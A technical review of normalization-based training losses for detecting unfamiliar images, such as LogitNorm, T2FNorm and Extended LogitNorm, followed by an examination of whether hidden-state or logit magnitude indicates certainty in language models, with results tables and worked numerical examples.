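The vector that enters the softmax always has length 1/t. In the opening example, the dog photograph had logits of 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 at a feature norm of 2, and 8, 3 and 1 at a norm of 10. With t = 0.04, LogitNorm turns both sets into 23.3, 8.7 and 2.9, so both have the same loss, almost zero. The near-tied logits 5, 4.5 and 1 become 18.4, 16.5 and 3.7, which give "dog" a probability of 0.86. The loss is then 0.15, and the network can reduce it only by changing the vector's direction.

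### Why the temperature is so low

A fixed length limits how low the loss can go. Each scaled logit lies between −1/t and 1/t. With k classes, the correct class would do best if its logit were 1/t and all the others were −1/t. Its probability would then be

p = e^(1/t) / (e^(1/t) + (k − 1)e^(−1/t)) = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)e^(−2/t))

The loss is −ln p, so it can never fall below

ln(1 + (k − 1)e^(−2/t))

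For ten classes and a t of 1, this is ln(1 + 9 × 0.135), or 0.797.

The true minimum is higher, because a vector of length 1/t can't have every entry at 1/t or −1/t. The largest lead the correct class can have over all the others at once is √(k/(k − 1)) / t. Putting this in place of 2/t gives the lowest loss the network can actually reach. For ten classes:

| t | Length of scaled logits | Lower bound by Wei and colleagues | Lowest reachable loss | Highest probability of correct class |
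|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.797 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

With t at 1, even a perfect logit vector would give the correct class a probability of only 0.24. The minimum loss is therefore high, which Wei and colleagues warn can make training difficult. If t is very low, the loss almost vanishes before the vector clearly points to one class. At 0.001, for example, a difference of 0.01 between two entries of the unit vector becomes 10.

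Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.05, using random noise in place of unfamiliar images, and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The search takes a lot of computation because each value requires training another network.

At this setting, the logit vectors inside the loss have length 25, about twice the average length in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. LogitNorm therefore allows high confidence inside the training loss, and the network's confidence is low only when it is computed from the raw logits.

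### Results on unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, once with each loss. They then used softmax confidence to detect images from six other collections. The table gives the FPR95:

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13% | 28.64% | 84.11% | 70.67% |
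| House numbers | 50.33% | 8.03% | 79.09% | 45.98% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 33.34% | 2.37% | 67.94% | 13.93% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 42.52% | 10.93% | 82.21% | 68.68% |
| iSUN scenes | 46.56% | 12.28% | 84.50% | 71.47% |
| Places365 scenes | 60.23% | 31.64% | 81.09% | 80.20% |
| Average | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |

Classification accuracy barely changed. It was 94.69% with LogitNorm and 94.75% with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and 75.12% and 75.23% on CIFAR-100.

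Part of LogitNorm's improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the weak baseline, since softmax confidence in an ordinary network is a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs. Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score lowers the average FPR95 from 49.52% to 26.82% without retraining. LogitNorm's average is 15.65%, still about 11 points lower.

For networks trained on CIFAR-100, LogitNorm hardly improved detection of Places365 scenes. With the energy score, the FPR95 on these scenes rose slightly, from 79.72% to 80.73%. Much of the large average gain on CIFAR-100 came from images of house numbers and cropped LSUN scenes.

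Unlike Objectosphere, LogitNorm needs no examples of unfamiliar images. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs as a problem and describes training on stand-ins for such inputs as a common remedy.

### Longer and shorter logits after training

The LogitNorm loss ignores the length of the raw logits, yet their lengths separate familiar from unfamiliar images much better than under cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues measured average norms on CIFAR-10 images and house numbers:

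| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ratio | Average FPR95, all six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.52% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on the logit norm | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 15.65% |

Softmax confidence is also more sensitive to differences in length between short logit vectors than between long ones. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence is above 0.999 at both average cross-entropy norms, 12.80 and 10.91, but 0.35 and 0.16 at the LogitNorm averages of 1.48 and 0.49. A blind guess would have a confidence of 0.10. Individual images' norms vary around these averages. In one example, the cross-entropy network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar one, while the LogitNorm network gave 0.66 and 0.14.

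Wei and colleagues used the penalty in the second row to test whether short logits are enough. They added λ‖f‖ to the cross-entropy loss, with λ = 0.05. This made all logit vectors short, but those of house numbers remained almost as long as those of CIFAR-10 images, and detection was worse than with no penalty. A larger λ sometimes prevented training from converging. The improvement under LogitNorm therefore depends on the relative difference in length, not just on a small average length.

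*T2FNorm* provides a more direct test of whether length carries the information. Its authors, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, normalize the feature vector instead of the logits, multiply it by 10, and pass it to the final layer. They do this both in training and when the network chooses a class, but not when they compute its OOD score. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature norms were as follows:

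| Training | CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

When Regmi and colleagues used unnormalized features for scoring, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 19.7%. When they normalized the features for scoring as well as in training, it rose to 48.66%, not far below the 53.4% of an ordinary network. The trained network and the feature directions were the same in both cases, so most of the improvement over the ordinary network depended on feature length.

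### Why the gap widens

Wei and colleagues explain why cross-entropy produces large logits, but they leave open why LogitNorm improves detection of unfamiliar images and call for a more rigorous theory. Their intuition is that a network with nothing to gain from larger outputs will make cautious predictions, especially far from the training data. This explains why logits are smaller in general, but not why they shrink more for unfamiliar images.

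Regmi and colleagues attribute the gap to missing features, in line with the familiarity hypothesis, and the measured norms fit this explanation. The final layer of the T2FNorm network also relied more on particular features, since its weights varied about ten times as much as those of a LogitNorm network. But missing features should also shorten vectors in an ordinary network, where the ratio was only 1.13, so they alone don't explain why normalization increases the ratio.

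They also suggest that training places familiar images on the surface of a sphere, and cite the average norm of these images' features, 0.90 to 1, as evidence. But training rescales the features to a length of 10 before computing the loss, so their original length doesn't affect the loss. A norm close to 1 may just result from the starting weights, learning rate and weight decay.

The growth mechanism of cosine losses could help explain the difference. LogitNorm ignores the length of the logit vector just as a cosine loss ignores the length of an embedding. Updates should therefore lengthen the logit vectors of training images and similar images more than those of unfamiliar images. Cross-entropy also rewards larger class weights and stronger features, which can enlarge the logits of unfamiliar images that share some of those features. LogitNorm removes this reward. Together, these effects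 would explain both the smaller norms and the larger ratio, but neither group tested this explanation by tracking how individual updates change the lengths of the logit vectors of unfamiliar images.

Another explanation involves neural collapse, in which, late in training, the feature vectors of each class cluster around their average and the class weights align with these averages. Haas, Yolland and Rabus studied its relation to normalization and OOD detection in *Linking neural collapse and l2 normalization* (2022). Later papers summarise their finding differently. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), normalization brings about neural collapse earlier in training and improves OOD detection, while according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), features close to neural collapse make detection harder and normalization partly offsets this.

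An experiment in *Don't Collapse Your Features* suggests that compact classes are not enough for good OOD detection. A loss that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class made detection worse, while the paper's own method, which normalizes features without such a pull, did better. That method scores images by Mahalanobis distance in several layers, so its success doesn't show that the norm itself was informative.

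*Beyond the Class Subspace* also describes a detector by Liu and colleagues that measures how well a feature vector aligns with the weight vector of its predicted class and adds a separate term for the feature norm. Such a detector can use the norm without relying on softmax confidence to combine it correctly with direction.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

LogitNorm's raw confidence values are far too low to use as probabilities. Wei and colleagues measured expected calibration error before and after temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by a single number T. T is usually the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled images.

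| Dataset | Training | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 3.20% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 66.95% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.69% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 70.45% | 1.67% |

LogitNorm replaced the networks' mild overconfidence with extreme underconfidence. If a network is underconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its accuracy minus its average confidence. By this calculation, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was about 28%, although its accuracy was about 95%. The CIFAR-100 network's average confidence was about 5%, and its accuracy was about 75%.

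This follows from the short logits. Even in the best direction, a logit vector of length 1.48 must be lengthened about 3.3 times to reach 95% confidence with ten classes, so T must be about 0.3. Fitting T on held-out images applies the same correction to all images. Most of the final calibration comes from this step, and LogitNorm's remaining advantage over cross-entropy is only 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100.

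Detection doesn't require correct probabilities, because FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection either. The cross-entropy network's calibration error of 0.66% was measured only on CIFAR-10 images, and T was fitted without any house numbers.

Calibration and detecting unfamiliar images can even require different treatment of the same logits. Ding and colleagues tested a LogitNorm network on CIFAR-10 and found that its raw logits gave a calibration error of 58.7%. Dividing the logits by their norm and by the temperature t, as in training, reduced the error to 4.1% without fitting a new temperature. But this division also removes the differences in length, which T2FNorm needed to detect unfamiliar images.

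### When better norms don't suit a detector

The gain from LogitNorm also depends on the detector that reads the logits. Regmi and colleagues compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10, again by average FPR95:

| Network and score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, softmax confidence | 53.4% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-18, energy | 37.7% | 37.0% | 17.9% |
| DenseNet, softmax confidence | 48.8% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
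| DenseNet, energy | 30.3% | 73.9% | 20.0% |

With the energy score, LogitNorm did much worse than cross-entropy in the DenseNet, but Wei and colleagues had found that it improved results with that score in their 40-layer network.

The scale of the logits may explain the conflict. When logits are small, the energy score depends largely on their average rather than on the highest one. Wei and colleagues set the temperature of the energy score to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the logits by 10, whereas Regmi and colleagues describe their energy score as having no such settings. T2FNorm multiplies its features by 10 before scoring, which gives the highest logit more influence. Testing LogitNorm with the same scaling in the same DenseNet would show how much of the failure is due to scale.

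T2FNorm's advantage over LogitNorm with softmax confidence is small. Averaged over the three networks, T2FNorm's result was 21.0% and LogitNorm's was 22.9% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they were 65.1% and 67.6%. Regmi and colleagues tested only networks trained on these small photographs and warn that the results may not extend to higher resolutions.

### Extended LogitNorm

Ding and colleagues tested LogitNorm on larger photographs and also found a side effect, which they call dimensional collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features varied almost entirely along a few directions. Such a network has discarded information that some detectors, or a later task, might need.

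They also trained a network with only two features so they could plot the vectors directly. The vectors for house numbers gathered near the origin, an effect they call origin collapse. This also happens under cross-entropy, but they argue that LogitNorm encourages it because dividing by the logit norm amounts to dividing by the distance from the origin.

Their remedy, Extended LogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries instead. A decision boundary is where two classes have equal logits. If m is the predicted class and c is the number of classes, the distance is

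D(z) = 1/(c − 1) × Σ_(i≠m) |(w_m − w_i) · z + b_m − b_i| / ‖w_m − w_i‖

Suppose the three class weights in the dog example have length 1 and are at right angles, so any two are 1.41 apart. With logits of 8, 3 and 1, "dog" leads the other two classes by 5 and 7, and the distances to the two boundaries are 3.54 and 4.95. The loss divides the logits by the average distance, 4.24, which gives 1.89, 0.71 and 0.24.

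The method has no temperature to tune, and the example suggests this is because the network effectively learns its own. If all class weights are equally far apart, the winning logit's average lead after this division equals the distance between two weights, which is 1.41 here. The network can increase this lead by moving its class weights further apart.

Ding and colleagues argue that the new divisor prevents collapse because it can be zero at many points. With 512 features and ten classes, all the distances are zero throughout a 503-dimensional space, whereas the feature norm is zero only at the origin. They treat the points where the divisor is smallest as optimal for training.

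That argument is questionable. Dividing by the logit norm makes the LogitNorm loss independent of length, so moving a vector towards the origin doesn't lower it. Without biases, the same is true of Extended LogitNorm, because doubling z doubles both the logits and the distances. The two losses treat directions differently, which seems a more likely reason that they produce different features. The collapse was measured directly, so that result holds even if the explanation for it is wrong.

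Ding and colleagues used a benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, such as textures and house numbers. The tables give the FPR95 of softmax confidence. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1K contains all 1,000.

| Training set, near images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
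| CIFAR-10 | 48.17% | 29.34% | 26.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.80% | 62.89% | 59.48% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.82% | 56.46% | 54.99% |
| ImageNet-1K | 65.68% | 68.56% | 64.54% |

| Training set, far images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.72% | 13.81% | 13.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.70% | 53.61% | 46.86% |
| ImageNet-200 | 35.43% | 26.11% | 25.08% |
| ImageNet-1K | 51.45% | 31.32% | 27.74% |

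LogitNorm improved detection of far images in every case but worsened detection of near images in three of the four. Extended LogitNorm reduced this decline but did not eliminate it on CIFAR-100. The pattern fits the familiarity hypothesis, since a new class that shares most of its features with a known one should still get a long vector.

Extended LogitNorm has a clearer advantage with some other detectors. SCALE, which rescales features after training, wrongly accepted 67.49% of far images with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 13.18% with one trained using Extended LogitNorm. But on near images for ImageNet-200, SCALE's FPR95 rose from 57.29% to 60.10%.

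Softmax confidence did much worse in all three networks on a harder ImageNet-200 test, where the known images also included altered or differently collected versions of the same classes. The two newer losses helped less with far images, for which the FPR95 was 73.75% with cross-entropy, 68.80% with LogitNorm and 67.57% with Extended LogitNorm. For near images, cross-entropy was again slightly ahead, at 84.19% compared with 85.57% for LogitNorm and 84.90% for Extended LogitNorm. A detector has to accept corrupted photographs of known classes while rejecting clear photographs of new ones, and these scores often failed to do both.

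Extended LogitNorm also recovered some of the accuracy that LogitNorm had lost. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.47% with cross-entropy, 76.06% with LogitNorm and 77.37% with Extended LogitNorm. On ImageNet-200, Extended LogitNorm was the most accurate, at 87.12% compared with 86.58% for cross-entropy.

The calibration results again depend on how one scales the logits at test time:

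| Training | Raw logits | Logits divided by norm and t | Logits divided by boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| LogitNorm | 58.7% | 4.1% | 52.3% |
| Extended LogitNorm | 26.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Extended LogitNorm, the method Ding and colleagues propose, has the lowest calibration error in their table. However, cross-entropy has a lower error with raw logits and LogitNorm has a lower error with normalized logits, which contradicts their claim that Extended LogitNorm is best under every scaling. Extended LogitNorm's raw logits are still badly calibrated, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary temperature scaling.

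They tested only ResNets, not vision transformers. This gap matters because *Mahalanobis++* reported that unfamiliar images can have longer feature vectors than known ones in many ImageNet networks.

### Normalizing the logits of a finished network

In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) take networks trained in the usual way and normalize the logits only when they compute confidence. They study selective classification, in which a system answers when its confidence is high enough and passes the remaining images to a person or another system.

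This method subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm, and uses the largest value as the confidence. The p-norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results, and takes the pth root. When p is 2, it is the Euclidean norm, and a higher p gives more weight to the largest entries. For logits of 8, 3 and 1, subtracting the average leaves 4, −1 and −3. If p is 4, the norm is 4.29 and the confidence is 0.93. For logits of 5, 4.5 and 1, where the top two are nearly tied, the confidence is 0.58. Multiplying all the logits in either example by 10 leaves the confidence unchanged.

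Cattelan and Silva tuned p on held-out images and tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. They scored each confidence measure on a scale where 0 means that it ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones and 1 means that it ranks them at random:

| Confidence measure | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Largest raw logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Softmax confidence with a tuned temperature | 0.196 | 0.184 |
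| Largest logit after p-norm normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

In the EfficientNet, normalization reduced the ranking error by about 62% relative to softmax confidence. No threshold could previously reduce the error rate on accepted images to 2%, but the normalized network reached that rate while accepting 55.3% of the images. Tuning a single temperature produced most of this gain, however, so removing differences in norm was not the main cause.

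In VGG16, p-norm normalization made confidence slightly worse. The tuned methods brought considerable gains in 58 of the 84 networks, and in the other 26, softmax confidence was already about as good as the alternatives.

Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high softmax confidence tended to rank their errors well, while the networks that normalization improved most had been underconfident. They had instead expected large logits to mark overconfident mistakes, which normalization would correct. They suspect the cause is training methods that use soft labels, such as label smoothing, which gives a little probability to every wrong class. A network trained this way may spread too much probability over classes that are clearly wrong, and a high p reduces the influence of those classes' logits.

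The gains also carried over to corrupted images. A ResNet-50 was 80.84% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. To keep that accuracy at the second of five levels of corruption, it could accept 52.31% of images using softmax confidence and 58.58% using the normalized logit. The tuning used only uncorrupted photographs, and Cattelan and Silva found that fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result on ImageNet.

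## Does this evidence support reading magnitude as certainty inside language models?

The evidence from image networks doesn't directly apply to language models, because a language model removes differences in the overall length of its internal vector just before it computes probabilities. In some cases, a longer vector even makes the model less confident.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Like an image classifier, it learns by softmax cross-entropy, with a logit for every possible token. Its targets are often ambiguous. "The capital of France is" nearly always continues with "Paris", but "She bought a" can continue in thousands of ways. As in the calculation for ambiguous image labels, the loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can't adjust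 these probabilities through the length of its feature vector.

### How normalization removes length

Most language models are transformers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the hidden state, and every layer adds its own output to this running sum. Before the output layer, the model applies a normalization step, usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm. For a state x with d entries, RMSNorm computes

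RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where γ holds one learned factor per entry and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The denominator equals ‖x‖/√d, so every state has length √d before the multiplication by γ. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries and then does the same. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe it as projecting states onto a sphere. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, doubling x changes nothing.

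If we include γ in the token's weight vector w_k and ignore biases, the logit of token k is

√d × ‖w_k‖ × cos θ_k

The first two factors are the same for every input, so only the angle varies. The argument that cross-entropy rewards longer vectors therefore fails for the final hidden state. The growth argument for cosine losses might still apply, since the gradient is again perpendicular to the vector. But this growth would make states longer for familiar text, not for answers the model is certain of, and the shared weights of many layers could cancel the effect.

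Length does matter between layers, because a long state is harder for later layers to change, whether or not it points to the right answer. Each layer receives a normalized copy of the state but adds its output to the original. An output of length 3, added at a right angle, turns a state of length 10 by about 17 degrees but a state of length 100 by less than 2.

The norm also depends on a token's position. In GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, Baroni and colleagues found that the norm of the first token's state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, close to ten times the norm at other positions. The model has almost no context for predicting what follows the first token, so this large norm can't be a sign of certainty. The first token's state resembles the large-norm vectors that vision transformers produce for empty background.

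### A longer state with lower confidence

Suppose a hidden state has a part of length 8 that determines the prediction and a perpendicular part of length 6 that has no effect on the logits. The whole state has length √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the ratio of the useful part's length to the total is 8/10 = 0.80. If the second part grows to 15, the total length rises to 17 and the ratio falls to 8/17 = 0.47. After normalization, the useful part is smaller than before, so all the logits shrink.

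To turn this into probabilities, suppose that normalization sets every state to length 10, that all token weights have norm 1, and that the useful part has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with the only three candidate tokens:

| Useful part | Part without effect on logits | Length of state | Share | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 15 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 30 | 34 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
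| 15 | 6 | 16.2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The second and fourth states have nearly the same length but different confidence. The second and third have the same confidence, although one is twice as long as the other. Confidence therefore depends on which part of the state supplies the length, not on length alone.

### Neurons that work this way

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that trained models contain such a mechanism. They studied neurons in the last layer, each of which adds a fixed output vector to the state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few of these neurons have unusually large output vectors but barely favour any token over another. These few are called entropy neurons because changing their activation mainly changes the entropy of the output.

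The output layer of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space that have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons add to the state almost entirely along these directions, which correspond to the part that grew from 6 to 15 in the example.

To test whether the neurons act through length, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a text sample and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the final LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value, so the change in length could have no effect. For example, if the loss changes by 0.10 in the first run and 0.02 in the second, 80% of the neuron's effect depends on length.

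Over 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the denominator made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in all seven models they examined, though the strength of the neurons varied. Length accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

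In a further experiment, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences in which a 100-token passage appeared twice, which let the model predict the second copy from the first with high confidence. One entropy neuron became more active during the second copy. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average during the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

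On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern. Such a neuron hedges against confident errors by increasing the norm of the state.

These experiments show that added length can lower confidence. They don't show that long states generally go with low confidence, because other neurons and layers also change the length. Models can also adjust confidence without using length. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that directly raise or lower the logits of common tokens, which moves the output towards or away from overall word frequencies.

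### Later checks of the mechanism

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with division by a constant, one normalization step at a time, and retraining briefly after each replacement. If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working once it is removed. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. A model that was retrained the same way but kept LayerNorm showed a weaker effect than the original, so retraining explains only part of the change.

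The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error was 0.034. The paper lists the original's error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is probably 0.019. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons is only one cause of the overconfidence.

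In models without LayerNorm, the length of the state affects the logits again, as in an ordinary image classifier. But these models aren't a clean test of whether length follows certainty, because their retraining penalised differences in length between tokens.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar effect with a different method. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many learned directions, and found several directions with little effect on the logits. Removing the information along one of them changed the output entropy considerably, but the change was smaller when they froze the RMSNorm denominator. Some of the others had almost no effect on entropy.

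Entropy neurons also seem to remain after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. The comparison identified the neurons by their weights, so it shows that they are still present but not that they still act through vector length.

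### Three kinds of magnitude

"Magnitude" in a language model can mean the length of the whole state, its length along one direction, or the scale of the logits. Between the first two rows of the example, the length of the whole state rises from 10 to 17, its length along the useful direction stays at 8, and the scale of the logits falls by about 41%. Evidence about one of these quantities therefore doesn't support a claim about another without further argument.

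### The length of the whole state

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden-state norms and output entropy while four small models answered questions designed to elicit false beliefs. They treat norm and entropy as partly linked but distinct. Norms have no common scale across model families, so comparing models from different families can't show whether larger norms go with correct answers within one model.

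A closer test uses the distance between hidden states in successive layers. An earlier method, Chain-of-Embeddings, assumes that correct answers involve longer steps and smaller changes of angle, and combines the two into a score. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of this score with measures taken from the output. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct from wrong answers:

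| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Step length and angle, version R | 54.2% | 47.2% |
| Step length and angle, version C | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Output entropy | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Energy score from raw logits | 68.2% | 68.0% |

Version R was near chance on average, and its direction wasn't stable. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it reached 65.4% in the smaller model but 32.3% in the larger one, where the answers it rated as more certain were usually the wrong ones. Srey and colleagues got consistently better results by using labelled answers to fit a simple classifier to step length and angle. These two measures therefore contain some information about errors, but how they relate to errors has to be learned for each setting.

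Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, found useful information after removing the absolute scale. From the vectors that each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds to the state, they computed the size of each addition relative to the average, how sharply the additions change direction, and how well each aligns with the final sum. Multiplying all the additions by 5 would leave these features unchanged.

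A linear classifier trained on the features and the softmax confidence ranked errors better than softmax confidence alone in 41 of 45 combinations of nine models and five multiple-choice datasets. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds, fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. Part of these gains may come from training on labelled errors, which softmax confidence alone doesn't use. The result shows that an error signal doesn't require absolute length, but it doesn't rule out that absolute length would help.

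Many other studies train linear classifiers on hidden states, but these provide little evidence about the norm, because it depends on the squares of the entries and a linear classifier can only add up weighted entries. *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that standardising each hidden-state feature separately before training such classifiers made virtually no difference. This doesn't test the norm either, because the standardised vectors can still have different norms.

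A convincing test would measure whether the norm of hidden states from the same layer and token position predicts errors among answers with similar softmax confidence. It would also have to control for text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a score based on hidden states that separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length.

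Researchers should also decide before the test whether a high score means certainty. In Saghir's data on hate speech, a distance score ranked the unusual class in the wrong direction more often than not (AUROC 0.444), although a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644.

Changing the length of the whole state is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. Multiplying the final state by 2 can't change the output, because the final normalization removes the factor. Multiplying an earlier state by 2 does have an effect, but every later layer receives a normalized copy, so the state's length matters only relative to what those layers add. Doubling the state is therefore the same as halving everything they add. For example, if a state has length 10 and later layers add a total of 10 at a right angle to it, the state turns by 45 degrees. If we double the state first, the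 same additions turn it by only 27 degrees. Any change in confidence could then simply reflect the weaker influence of the later layers.

### Length along one direction

The length of a state along a direction, also called its projection, is the dot product of the state with a vector of length 1 in that direction. Researchers find candidate directions by comparing states from different answers, such as confident and unconfident ones.

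*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning and sometimes abandon an answer they have proposed. In Olmo 3 32B and Qwen 3 32B, the projection onto a confidence direction had correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with whether the model committed to its proposed answer. The models' verbally stated confidence correlated more weakly, at 0.33 and 0.26. In a third model, Distill 32B, the projection's correlation with commitment was zero. In all three, a larger projection was associated with a lower probability of backtracking, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68.

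This is better evidence for reading magnitude as certainty than any of the results on whole-state length, though it concerns whether the model keeps its answer more than whether the answer is correct. There may also be no single direction of this kind. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several directions that predict whether an answer is correct, and they worked best about half to three quarters of the way through the models' layers.

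Output probabilities are hard for these methods to beat. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) better than classifiers on hidden states did in all six models above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157 AUROC. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output measures into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

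*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) found a similar ranking when predicting whether a model could safely stop at an intermediate layer. A linear classifier on all 896 entries of the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, while confidence computed from the logits at that layer reached 0.78 to 0.85.

To show that a projection encodes certainty, researchers would need to change it and observe a change in confidence. *Detection Without Correction* added multiples of its hallucination directions to the states of seven models and corrected none of the false answers. This shows that the directions don't control whether the model answers correctly, but it isn't strong evidence against reading them as certainty, because lowering a model's confidence wouldn't supply a fact it lacks.

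A cleaner intervention would change the projection and then rescale the rest of the state to keep its total length the same. Otherwise, the length of the projection is easy to confuse with the length of the whole state. For example, a projection of 4 can come from a state of length 10 with a cosine of 0.4 or from a state of length 40 with a cosine of 0.1. After normalization, the first projection is four times as large as the second. If the projection encodes certainty, changing it should make the model give a definite answer more or less often, while mostly preserving how it ranks the possible answers. Changing the projection onto a random direction by the same amount should have a much smaller effect.

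### The scale of the logits

Some methods treat large logits as a sign of strong evidence. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) argues that the softmax discards the strength of this evidence. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the same reasoning. It takes the highest logits for each token, sets negative ones to zero, and uses their sum as the total evidence.

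However, adding 10 to every logit raises this sum without changing the probabilities or the loss, so training doesn't determine their overall level. The network could learn to raise the level for familiar inputs, but the loss doesn't directly reward this. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which also builds an uncertainty score from raw logits, acknowledges a related problem, saying that cross-entropy is invariant to the scale of the logits. Strictly, cross-entropy is invariant to adding a constant to every logit, but not to multiplying the logits by one.

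In tests by Srey and colleagues, the energy score, which depends on the overall level of the logits, was on average less than one point better than output entropy, but the differences on single datasets were much larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy score reached 83.7% on mathematics problems, compared with 61.5% for entropy, but only 67.5% on trivia questions, compared with 78.6% for entropy. The level of the logits may therefore add information on some tasks, but it isn't a reliable replacement for the probabilities.

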